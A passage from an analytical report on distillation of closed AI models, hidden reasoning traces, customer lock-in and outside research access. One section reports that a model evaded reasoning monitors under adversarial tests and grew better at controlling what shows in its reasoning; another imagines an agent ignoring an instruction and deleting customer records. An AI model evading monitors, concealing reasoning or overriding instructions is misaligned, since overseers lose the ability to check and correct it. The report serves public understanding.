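A likely cause is that SFT teaches habits along with knowledge. A trace shows how its author explores a problem, how much working it writes down, and when it checks its work, and these habits suit the model that developed them. A strong teacher might skip two lines of algebra because it can do them reliably without writing them out. A student that copies the shortcut will get the algebra wrong, even if it could have solved the problem in its own slower way. A long-winded teacher can cause the opposite problem by training the student to keep rechecking a correct result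 until it reaches its length limit. The student often still has the underlying ability, and a little further training on its own earlier text can restore much of the lost performance.

Teachers do differ in this way. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares several open-weight teachers and describes the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as concise and R1's as more detailed. Its experiments use students with no chat training, partly to avoid a clash between the teacher's style and one the student has already learned.

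The training method also matters. The Olmo developers took responses from Qwen3 32B, paired each with a worse one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size, and trained their model to prefer the better response. Qwen3 32B responses that had lowered the model's scores in supervised fine-tuning raised them when used this way. A company with millions of Claude's outputs may likewise get little from them until it finds the right method.

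A weak teacher model that shows its reasoning can be better than a strong one that doesn't. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), student models with 14 billion parameters consistently gained more from teachers that reasoned explicitly, even when those teachers were smaller or less accurate. This supports the providers' belief that hiding a model's reasoning makes the model less useful to copy. It also supports Lambert's argument, because an open-weight model with visible reasoning can be a better teacher than a closed one without it.

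It is unclear how far these results apply to Claude or GPT, because researchers can't obtain the raw traces of current closed models to include them in the comparison. The students were also much smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger student may be able to use a stronger teacher's methods.

### Practice tasks are for sale, or a developer can build them

A developer that relies on RL needs many tasks for its model to attempt. It also needs environments, which are software where the model works and where a program or another model scores the result. One environment might be a copy of a travel website, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city for certain dates. Another might contain a program with a bug, which the model must fix so that the program passes its tests. Neither environment requires text from a closed model.

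Specialised companies sell both. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of 200 to 2,000 dollars per task, so a thousand tasks would cost between 200,000 and 2 million dollars. A copy of a simple website costs about 20,000 dollars, and a copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around 300,000 dollars. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

Companies that wait can pay less in this market. Lambert (2026) says in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a few American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments and data, and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. He thinks people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook this. The lower price of non-exclusive deals makes his account plausible, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies are buying.

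Lambert gave a somewhat different account after visiting the Chinese laboratories the next month. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that the laboratories found China's data suppliers poor and often preferred to build environments themselves. Researchers spend much of their time on this work, and the biggest companies, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, can have their own data-labelling teams. Lambert had heard of American laboratories, by contrast, paying more than 10 million dollars for a single environment. Building in-house still lets a follower advance without closed models' reasoning, but it takes up researchers' time, which makes it less attractive than buying last year's environments cheaply.

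CNAS also cites the weakness of Chinese data suppliers as evidence that developers must be getting data by distillation. Interconnected accepts this for some companies but argues that the weakness is temporary, because selling training data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter. The newsletter predicts that suppliers will appear in China if there is demand, as they did in the United States.

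Interconnected also distinguishes independent laboratories, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, from those inside large technology companies, which can use data from their parents' other businesses. It predicts that the independents will suffer most if distillation ends, and noted that Anthropic had accused only them. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, which describes the largest campaign, doesn't fit this pattern, and suggests that a company with plenty of its own data may still want data from Claude.

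Environments can't fully replace worked examples, because RL needs some successes to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A frontier model's worked solutions are therefore most valuable in fields where the student model never succeeds, as in Lambert's physics example. Lambert himself expects open-weight developers to struggle in newer fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is more often private than in programming. His argument is strongest for maths and coding, where developers can easily find both tasks and teacher models.

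### Open-weight models can be the teachers

Olmo 3 shows how much a developer can do without closed models' traces. Its SFT set for reasoning contains about 2.3 million examples. Many of the traces for maths, programming and science problems came from QwQ-32B, and the developers used DeepSeek-R1 for chat and safety. They also used a closed model, GPT-4.1, to write code tests and tidy up some of the RL prompts. Those jobs need only its answers, so hiding its reasoning wouldn't have prevented them.

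Lambert expects distilling from open-weight models to become easier as the best of them improve. People who buy traces from an open-weight model can also inspect and modify the model, which he thinks may make it easier to distil from. But Olmo 3's developers had to change their method of preference training partly because, at the end of 2025, there were still so few models with visible reasoning to draw on.

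Critics use the term "distillation washing" for training a model on the outputs of an open-weight model that itself learned from Claude or GPT. CNAS describes the same process when it says that Chinese companies can freely distil one another's models. If this is common, withholding reasoning could slow every developer that trains on these open-weight models, directly or indirectly, because they pass on abilities from closed models. Lambert thinks that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to have learned from it. They could still have learned from earlier Claude models.

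Open-weight teachers are also less useful to the leading open-weight developer. They can bring weaker developers towards the level of its model, but it has no stronger open-weight teacher to learn from, so it must rely on its own research and RL, or on closed models. A student can surpass its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which for a time was better than the larger Claude Opus even though, in his account, much of its strength came from distillation. But surpassing the teacher requires good further training, which uses a lot of computing.

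### Epoch's estimate of what catching up requires

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) begins with poorer companies' shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To compete with a tenth of the computing, a company has to use it far more efficiently than its richer rivals do, so an improvement that helps everyone equally doesn't close the gap. Epoch considers three ways a poorer company might gain an advantage.

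An open-weight developer with less computing could keep up by inventing better methods. DeepSeek has produced important ones, and a shortage of computing gives researchers a reason to look for more efficient methods. But researchers need computing to test ideas, richer companies can pay more for talent, and some methods work best in very large training runs. Epoch thinks this route probably favours richer companies.

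A poorer company could copy methods that others have already shown to work. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's announcement of o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, before its full design was public. Withholding reasoning traces does little to stop such copying. However, richer companies also take ideas from poorer ones, particularly when the poorer ones publish their work. A follower also needs months for a new training run, while the leader continues to improve. Epoch doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold difference.

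The remaining option is to train on frontier models' outputs, which Epoch considers the most convincing explanation of how poorer companies could keep up. Its best-documented example is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The scores below are percentages on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The sizes are active parameters, those the model uses for each token.

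| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student keeps about nine-tenths of R1's AIME score. It is also much smaller relative to R1 than R1's active parameters suggest, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in all and uses a different selection for each token. The smallest student keeps 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on the AIME, so MATH alone would greatly overstate how much ability passed to it. Epoch's estimates of compute savings also vary by benchmark, with distillation replacing several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and hundreds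 of times or more on MATH.

Epoch says in a note that DeepSeek trained these students on R1's full token probabilities, but according to Guha and colleagues, DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning on questions, traces and answers. The second account makes the result more relevant to closed models, because anyone who obtained their traces could use the same method. The result is therefore evidence that full traces are powerful training material, even though DeepSeek gave its traces away.

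To estimate the effect on general ability, Epoch turns to Olmo 3, whose developers used about a sixth as many training tokens as those of the leading open-weight models of its size. Distillation was only one part of their method, so Epoch treats sixfold as the most it could have saved. The comparison is rough. Epoch says that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models on multiple benchmarks, and it beats Qwen3 32B on some tests, but the paper, *Olmo 3*, claims only to have narrowed the gap overall. The model's final version scores 57 per cent on GPQA, for example, against Qwen3's 67. Token counts also leave out the computing used for RL and failed experiments, so the saving in total computing may be different.

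Epoch thinks OpenAI's smaller models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people choosing between answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56 per cent of the time. The smaller models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation lets a company reach broad abilities close to the frontier with several times less computing, but not ten times less. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing could perform as though it had 40 per cent. That is a large benefit, and larger than Lambert's account suggests. But the estimate covers distillation from any stronger model, including open-weight ones. A company that gets most of the benefit from open-weight teachers would lose little if closed models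 became unavailable, and even less if they hid only their reasoning.

### How much text the companies collected

The volume of text in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed looks like more direct evidence. Lambert assumes that each exchange with Claude used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Applying his assumption to each company separately shows that their shares of this total were uneven.

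| Text | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 130–325 billion | Anthropic's count and Lambert's assumption |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 34–85 billion | The same |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 1.5–4 billion | The same |
| Olmo 3's SFT set | 20 billion | Lambert |
| DeepSeek-R1's SFT set | 6.4 billion | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1's SFT set | 4.3 billion | DeepSeek's figures |

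The two numbers for R1 describe the same data, which DeepSeek also used to train the distilled Qwen models. In 2025 Epoch assumed 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek's table in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, which Epoch's 2026 article rounds to 4 billion. The lower number is better because it comes from a count.

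CNAS argues that the campaigns were enormous by comparing them with R1's SFT set of 6.4 billion tokens. It says that an equal split of the text would have given each of the three companies more than that whole set "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. DeepSeek actually collected less text from Claude than it had used for R1. But MiniMax may have collected 6 to 16 times as much as Olmo 3's entire SFT set, and Lambert agrees that a collection of that size could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

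The number of tokens is still a poor guide to how much the companies benefited. Lambert says that most distillation uses a model to process existing data, which can take many tokens to produce a few good ones. Some of the traffic may not have been for training, since the Chinese developers he met all talked about using Claude to build software. And if his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange includes hidden reasoning, the companies received less text than the totals suggest.

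The content of the training text also matters a great deal. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, with R1 writing the answers and the same number of training examples each time. The student model averaged 38.8 per cent across the eight tests when trained on the best source and 21.6 per cent when trained on the worst. They also got significant gains from more good data, by collecting up to 16 answers to each question. But Olmo 3's scores fell when its developers added more traces from a capable teacher.

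Small collections can also be valuable. Epoch concluded in 2025 that a limited amount of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces was enough to turn R1's base model into a competent reasoner, and suggested that OpenAI might want to keep its traces secret for this reason. So the modest size of DeepSeek's campaign, 150,000 exchanges, doesn't prove that it was harmless. Lambert calls that number barely enough for a substantial experiment and expects the exchanges to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but the effect depends partly on what DeepSeek asked for.

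### The experiment that would decide it

Lambert, Epoch and CNAS all accept that closed models' outputs help a student model. CNAS believes the gain is large enough to be a strategic threat, mainly because skilled companies work so hard to get the outputs. Epoch guesses that distillation in general reduces the computing needed several-fold. Lambert thinks closed models' contribution is shrinking and doubts that anyone could easily express it as a number of months. Epoch and Lambert could both be right if open-weight teachers can now provide most of the benefit. CNAS can be right only if closed models add a lot that open-weight teachers can't.

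CNAS's ideal test, which trains the same model with and without the distilled data, would show whether the data helped, but not whether it had to come from a closed model. To test that, researchers would need at least three versions of the same base model. The first would get SFT on traces from the best closed model, the second on traces from the best open-weight model, and the third only on text it had generated itself. All three would then get the same amount of RL. If the version trained on the closed model's traces did much better than the others, CNAS would be right about the value of closed models' reasoning. If the two versions trained on other models' traces did equally well, Lambert's view would hold, and their lead over the third version would test Epoch's estimate.

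The researchers would have to compare the models after RL, because an early lead might disappear as the others trained, or grow if the leading model earned more rewards. They would also need raw traces from a frontier model, and only the closed providers have those. CNAS cites an Epoch projection that training runs on this scale will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It recommends controlled experiments on smaller models instead, but warns that the results may not carry over. For example, using a closed model to grade tasks that take 10,000 tokens may have a very different effect from using it to grade tasks that take 10 million.

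## The case that withholding harms lawful developers, customers and researchers

Critics who hold the third view argue that the restrictions do little to stop determined copiers and place the greatest burden on people who follow the rules, including American open-weight developers, paying customers and academic researchers. Anthropic's terms of use bar companies from training competing models on Claude's outputs, but a company that runs thousands of fraudulent accounts has already decided to ignore those terms.

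The complaint covers two separate restrictions. Terms of use forbid competitors to train on a closed model's outputs, and the API hides the model's reasoning from everyone. The training ban mainly harms lawful developers and the hidden reasoning mainly customers and researchers, so a provider could help one group without helping the others.

### American developers who learn from Chinese models

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the clearest example of the developers' grievance. Thinking Machines, an American company, pretrained its Inkling model independently, then began supervised fine-tuning with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models. That was lawful, but doing the same with GPT or Claude would have broken the provider's terms.

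Moonshot is one of the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of harvesting Claude's outputs. If Kimi K2.5 was trained on those outputs, Thinking Machines may have learned from an American model, but later and through a Chinese company. Sequoia expects stricter enforcement to slow this practice but not stop it. Chinese laboratories would still be the first to train on each new closed model's outputs, and American open-weight developers would have to reproduce the model's abilities themselves or wait for a Chinese model that had them.

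Sequoia also worries about how much Western companies already depend on Chinese models. It cites ATOM's report, in which the share of new open-model adaptations built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever happens in China, but it can't count on getting the next version. According to Sequoia, Reuters has reported that Chinese authorities discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they have announced no policy. Even with the weights, a company can't rule out a backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour trained into the model to appear only after a particular trigger.

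Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, made a similar case in September 2026, when TechCrunch reported his call for an American distillation regime. The argument for one is that a ban which Chinese companies evade and American companies obey gives the Chinese companies an unintended advantage. Sequoia likewise wants closed providers to sell training rights to vetted Western companies. Both firms have a financial interest in the change because they invest in start-ups that would save money if they could learn from the best American models.

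Their argument depends on how much American open-weight developers lose by not having these teacher models. Sequoia accepts that distillation explains only part of China's lead in open models, and calls it "a meaningful share" of the advantage without measuring it. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) instead attributes the weakness of American open models to their being harder to make money from than closed models, where a company can charge for every query. In July 2026, Reflection AI, an American open-model company valued at 25 billion dollars, had yet to release a model. Permission to train on Claude wouldn't solve the problem of making money from an open model.

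American developers can also lawfully distill from some American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, though these date from 2025 and are well behind the company's current closed models. Distilling from the best closed models would presumably help more in new fields, where Lambert expects open-weight developers to struggle.

Closed providers have a good reason to stop even friendly companies from training on their models' outputs. If an American developer trained an open-weight model on Claude's outputs, a Chinese laboratory could download that model on the day of its release and distil from it without using fraudulent accounts. Sequoia's plan is meant to limit this by delaying access to the newest models and excluding the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities from the sale. The delay would protect the provider's lead but make the available models less useful for training others.

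Hidden reasoning adds little to these developers' difficulties while the terms of use ban training competing models. If OpenAI published every reasoning trace but kept its terms, Thinking Machines still couldn't train a competing model on those traces. If OpenAI lifted the ban but kept the traces hidden, Thinking Machines could use GPT to write tasks, solve problems and grade its own model's attempts. Sequoia's paradox is therefore an argument against the terms of use, and it is an argument against withholding reasoning only for a developer that already has permission to train.

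Critics also call the terms hypocritical because the providers trained their own models on unlicensed data. Sequoia makes this charge, noting that no leading American model would exist if developers had been unable to train on the open web. The programmer Simon Willison, who collected the summer's public statements on open models in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), has drawn attention to a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson for dealing with the charge.

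### Paying for text that the customer can't read

Customers have a more direct complaint about hidden reasoning, because they pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for answer tokens. Anthropic warns that the billed token count won't match the text customers receive, even if they ask for a summary, because it charges for the original reasoning.

Sometimes a customer pays for reasoning and gets no answer. OpenAI counts reasoning towards the maximum response length that a customer sets, so a model can reach the limit before it writes anything visible, and the customer still pays for the prompt and the reasoning. OpenAI recommends that newcomers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Its API reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, but a customer can't tell whether the model used them to make progress or to repeat a failed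 approach. Anthropic's filters against extraction can also block a legitimate request that the customer still has to pay for, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

Customers of closed models have trouble getting a large bill explained or taking the record of their work to another provider. A lawyer's clients also pay for hours of thinking without asking to read every note, but they can ask the lawyer to explain a large bill and can take their file to another firm. Customers who care only about the result may not mind that the reasoning is withheld.

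### How stored reasoning ties a customer to one provider

Suppose a company uses an OpenAI model to find a fault in its payment system. The model reads sixty files, identifies three possible causes and rules out two. The company can save the model's commands and their results as ordinary text. But the model's reasons for ruling out those two causes may appear only in its encrypted reasoning, which only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

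A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task exceeds that limit, OpenAI can condense the earlier part of the conversation, a process it calls compaction. It encrypts the condensed version too. If the company running the task now wants to move it to Claude or to an open-weight model, it can hand over the files, the commands and whatever conclusions the first model wrote down. The new model can't read anything else, so it may investigate the two rejected causes again.

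*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from the software company Mozilla.ai, argues that this locks customers in more tightly than familiar methods such as a provider's own prompt formats. It makes a similar complaint about the memory that some providers keep between sessions, which customers can't easily search, correct or export. A company that has to delete one person's data may not be able to see whether that memory contains it.

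Mozilla.ai's main evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that the model must work out by playing, without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

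OpenAI then ran the games with its own settings, which kept the reasoning and compacted old text instead of dropping it. Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. The score compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people need. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

A newer model shows a larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the benchmark's standard setup, in which the model carries forward only visible notes of its own choosing, with one that uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort on games outside the public set:

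| Astra's reasoning effort | Score with visible notes | Score with OpenAI's stored reasoning | Approximate cost with visible notes | Approximate cost with stored reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |

A customer who wants the best results from Astra on long tasks therefore has a strong reason to let OpenAI manage the model's reasoning. The cheapest run in the table also used OpenAI's stored reasoning, so a customer who keeps everything in readable notes may pay more for a worse result.

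However, the scores overstate what a customer would lose by changing provider. In the standard setup, Astra loses its private reasoning after each move. A customer who transfers a half-finished task from OpenAI to Google loses the reasoning only once, and Google's model can then retain its own. OpenAI also changed two settings together and didn't say how much each contributed, so part of the gain may come from compaction.

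The improvement comes from keeping the reasoning, which doesn't require hiding it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can store its reasoning as plain text, read it and give it to a different model. The second model might not use this reasoning perfectly, but it would at least have a record of which causes the first had ruled out. Encryption makes the stored reasoning useless outside the provider's own systems.

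Customers can protect themselves by having the model write down its findings as it goes. Astra reached 62.7 per cent with visible notes, which suggests that a strong model can preserve much of what matters this way, at least when it reasons at length. Mozilla.ai recommends that developers keep their own readable record and treat the provider's stored reasoning as a temporary aid. It is building Otari, a tool for managing models and agents from different providers, so it would gain if developers took its advice.

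Stored reasoning also makes it harder to choose a provider. A high benchmark score may depend on settings that a customer can't reproduce with another company's model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, acknowledges that using different settings for different providers raises "a potential parity issue", but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups.

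### Finding out why an agent failed

When an agent deletes a folder of customer records, the log shows the command it used but not why it used it. The agent may have mistaken the folder for a test copy, in which case clearer folder names might prevent another accident. Or it may have noticed an instruction to leave the folder alone and decided to ignore it, in which case the company should probably stop giving that agent permission to delete anything. The company could use a reasoning trace to tell which problem it has.

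The engineer Andrew O'Shei argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that withholding reasoning traces harms customers. He accepts that the traces aren't always reliable, but says they often give the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without them, he argues, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices, and someone may have to deal with damage they could have prevented by stopping the agent earlier.

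Anthropic offers a partial substitute. Some of its recent models write short progress updates between actions, which customers can choose to receive. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that it has found why a program never renews an expired login token and is about to edit a particular file. An engineer who reads this in time can stop the edit. But the update is the model's selective account of its work, so it is less useful for catching a model that has misunderstood its task or is concealing something.

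In Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of the visible reasoning were more detailed than the rest. Anthropic describes these lines as particularly helpful for people improving their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, summarises its reasoning from the first token.

### What outside researchers can't check

Researchers often need to experiment on a model's reasoning as well as read it. They may want to delete a step to see whether the answer changes, which would suggest that the step mattered, or retrain the model to see how its reasoning shifts. They can do both with an open-weight model, but Anthropic requires customers to return encrypted reasoning unchanged, and nobody outside the company can retrain Claude's weights directly.

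Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* also reports that supporters of open models fear governments will treat distillation as theft of intellectual property and restrict open-weight models in general, including independently developed ones. Researchers would then lose the models they can study and still be unable to see inside the closed ones. Venkatasubramanian's warning is one researcher's account of what he needs, and it doesn't measure how much research hidden reasoning has already prevented.

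Researchers can use open-weight models to show that a kind of failure is possible and to test methods for detecting it, but they can't establish from those models how often the failure occurs in GPT or Claude. They might find that gpt-oss rarely conceals its intentions in its reasoning, but that result may not hold for Astra, a much stronger model with different training, and only OpenAI can run the same test on Astra's raw traces.

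OpenAI's safety claims show why withholding reasoning matters. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check its models' reasoning for signs of harmful plans. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers had told it to try. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding a second line of reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

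An outside researcher can test the last claim by giving both models tasks and watching what they do. But evidence of hidden messages would be in the exact wording of the trace, and a summary written by another model could erase a message while keeping the apparent meaning. Outsiders therefore have to take OpenAI's finding on trust. To its credit, OpenAI did publish an unflattering result about its own monitors, but outsiders could learn of it only because the company chose to disclose it.

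Independent testers have similar difficulties. ARC Prize could see the notes Astra carried forward, so it could describe how Astra tracked the games in its own compact notation. But in the runs with near-perfect scores, Astra also relied on stored reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. Testers could measure how well Astra played but had less evidence of how it did so.

This concern has support in the industry. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Willison says Microsoft organised in July 2026, warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator, and OpenAI added its name later. Many signatories have commercial reasons to support open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the companies that run them.

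### The providers' replies

Providers answer that they read the hidden reasoning themselves. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI regards reasoning traces as a potentially richer source of warning signs than actions and answers alone, and calls keeping them useful to monitors a core goal of its research. A provider's monitors can protect the public from some misuse, and they examine far more traces than any outside researcher could. But they look for the dangers the provider cares about. They wouldn't necessarily tell a customer that an agent had confused two folders, and they can't give the public an independent check on the provider.

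OpenAI originally argued for hiding traces because a model's reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring if the model is trained to make it presentable. That is a serious concern, but the harm would come from the training, and a company could publish traces without training on how they look. Hiding traces isn't sufficient protection either. Campus Technology reports that Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning, even though OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to customers.

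OpenAI's developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries, without mentioning competitors. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning while preventing misuse. Summaries are probably enough for many customers. Someone who asks for help with a tax calculation can see from a summary whether the model used the right allowance, and will rarely want to read thousands of words of reasoning.

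Summaries are less dependable for debugging. They can reveal that an agent misunderstood its instructions, but a failure may begin with a detail that the summary leaves out. If the model in the example of 1071 and 462 had not corrected its 157, a tidy summary might have made the error harder to trace. Because newer models provide summaries only on request, a company that didn't ask for them before an accident may have no record of the reasoning.

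A summary also makes it easier to move a task to another provider, because it shows the new model which approaches the first one tried, although any details it omits are lost. It doesn't help Thinking Machines, because the ban on training a competitor covers summaries as well as answers.

Researchers need a way to compare summaries with the original traces. A provider could let a few outside auditors do this under a confidentiality agreement, which would allow independent checks of its safety claims without publishing data that rivals could train on. This wouldn't help customers whose agents fail, because they need the full traces of their own tasks soon after something goes wrong. A rival could also collect those traces to train a student model, and a provider that returns them to every paying customer can't be sure that none is a rival.

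## How much a student model loses without the full reasoning

Whether a provider should worry about a rival collecting full traces depends on how much more the rival's model would learn from them than from the answers and summaries any customer can buy. Anthropic and OpenAI, which can test this with their own models' traces, both published experiments on it in the autumn of 2026. In both, students trained on full traces did better, by about 8 to 10 percentage points when they had plenty of room to reason. That is a real advantage, but it is much smaller than the one academic researchers found over students trained on bare answers, and a long run of reinforcement learning might reduce it.

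### Fixing software bugs

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) compares two versions of a pretrained Claude model trained on the work of Claude Opus 4.8, one on Opus's full reasoning and the other on summaries. Anthropic tested both students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model gets the project's code and a description of what is wrong, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the problems, and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent.

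The difference of 8.6 points comes to about 43 problems. The student trained on summaries failed on 28.2 per cent of the problems, and the one trained on full reasoning failed on 19.6 per cent. Full reasoning therefore reduced failures by about 30 per cent, a difference that a company choosing between two coding agents would notice.

The 8.6-point difference is unlikely to be due to luck on the test. With 500 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points, less than a third of 8.6. This doesn't account for luck in training, since two students trained on the same data can score differently.

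The summary-trained student still reached 89 per cent of the other's score, but the share of distillation's benefit that summaries provide depends on what the student would have scored without any help from Opus. If that score were 60 per cent, full reasoning added 20.4 points and summaries added 11.8, or 58 per cent as much. If it were only 20 per cent, summaries added 86 per cent as much as full reasoning.

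OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says that some of the benchmark's tests are flawed and that its problems have leaked into models' training data. Flawed tests can reject correct solutions, which would make the 30 per cent an underestimate. For example, if 5 per cent of the problems were impossible to pass, full reasoning would have removed 37 per cent of the avoidable failures. Leakage is harder to correct for. Solutions that the pretrained model had already memorised would help both students, but Opus may also have memorised some, and its full reasoning could pass on more of them than a summary would.

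### Exploiting security flaws

OpenAI made a similar comparison for security work, with an added round of RL, and published it in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives scores from the charts.

The teacher was a model of GPT-6 Astra's class, working on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started as copies of the same model. One trained on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that users can see, and the other on the exact traces. Both then went through a light round of RL that rewarded correct results. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in programs such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another security test. OpenAI also varied the reasoning budget, which limits how much the student can write while it works. After RL, the largest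 budget was about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count, and the small budget in the table was about 16,000.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget | Score with summaries | Score with full traces | Lead of full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench | After RL | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| ExploitBench | After RL | Small | 18.0% | 13.6% | −4.4 points |
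| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

The student trained on full traces did better than the one trained on summaries at the largest inference budget on both tests, before and after RL. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets". At the small budget, the summary-trained student did better.

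Raising the budget from about 16,000 tokens to 520,000 added 8.2 points to the ExploitBench score of the student trained on summaries and 22.4 points to that of the student trained on long traces. A likely reason for the reversal is that each student learned to work at the length of its examples. A student that imitates long traces may still be exploring when a small budget runs out, while one that imitates summaries finishes sooner but makes less use of a larger budget.

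The value of full traces therefore depends on how people use the student model. A company selling a quick, cheap assistant might lose nothing by training on summaries. Someone trying to break into one valuable system can let a model work for a long time, and OpenAI's results suggest that full traces help most in that case.

The teacher's tasks were defensive, but the tests measured offensive skills. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that exact traces teach general skills that carry over from one to the other. This is plausible, because a programmer looks for a flaw in much the same way whether they want to fix it or exploit it. But the student trained on summaries also ended up with considerable offensive skill, so hiding the traces would have made a dangerous copy weaker but not harmless. After RL, at the largest budget, this student reached 73 per cent of the score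 of the student trained on exact traces on ExploitBench, and 80 per cent on SEC-bench Pro.

### Students that see only answers

A customer who doesn't ask for a summary gets only the answer, and student models trained on answers alone can do extremely badly. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studied a defence in which the provider rewrites its traces to teach a student less. It compared students trained on the original traces, on rewritten traces and on answers alone. One student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and one test was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

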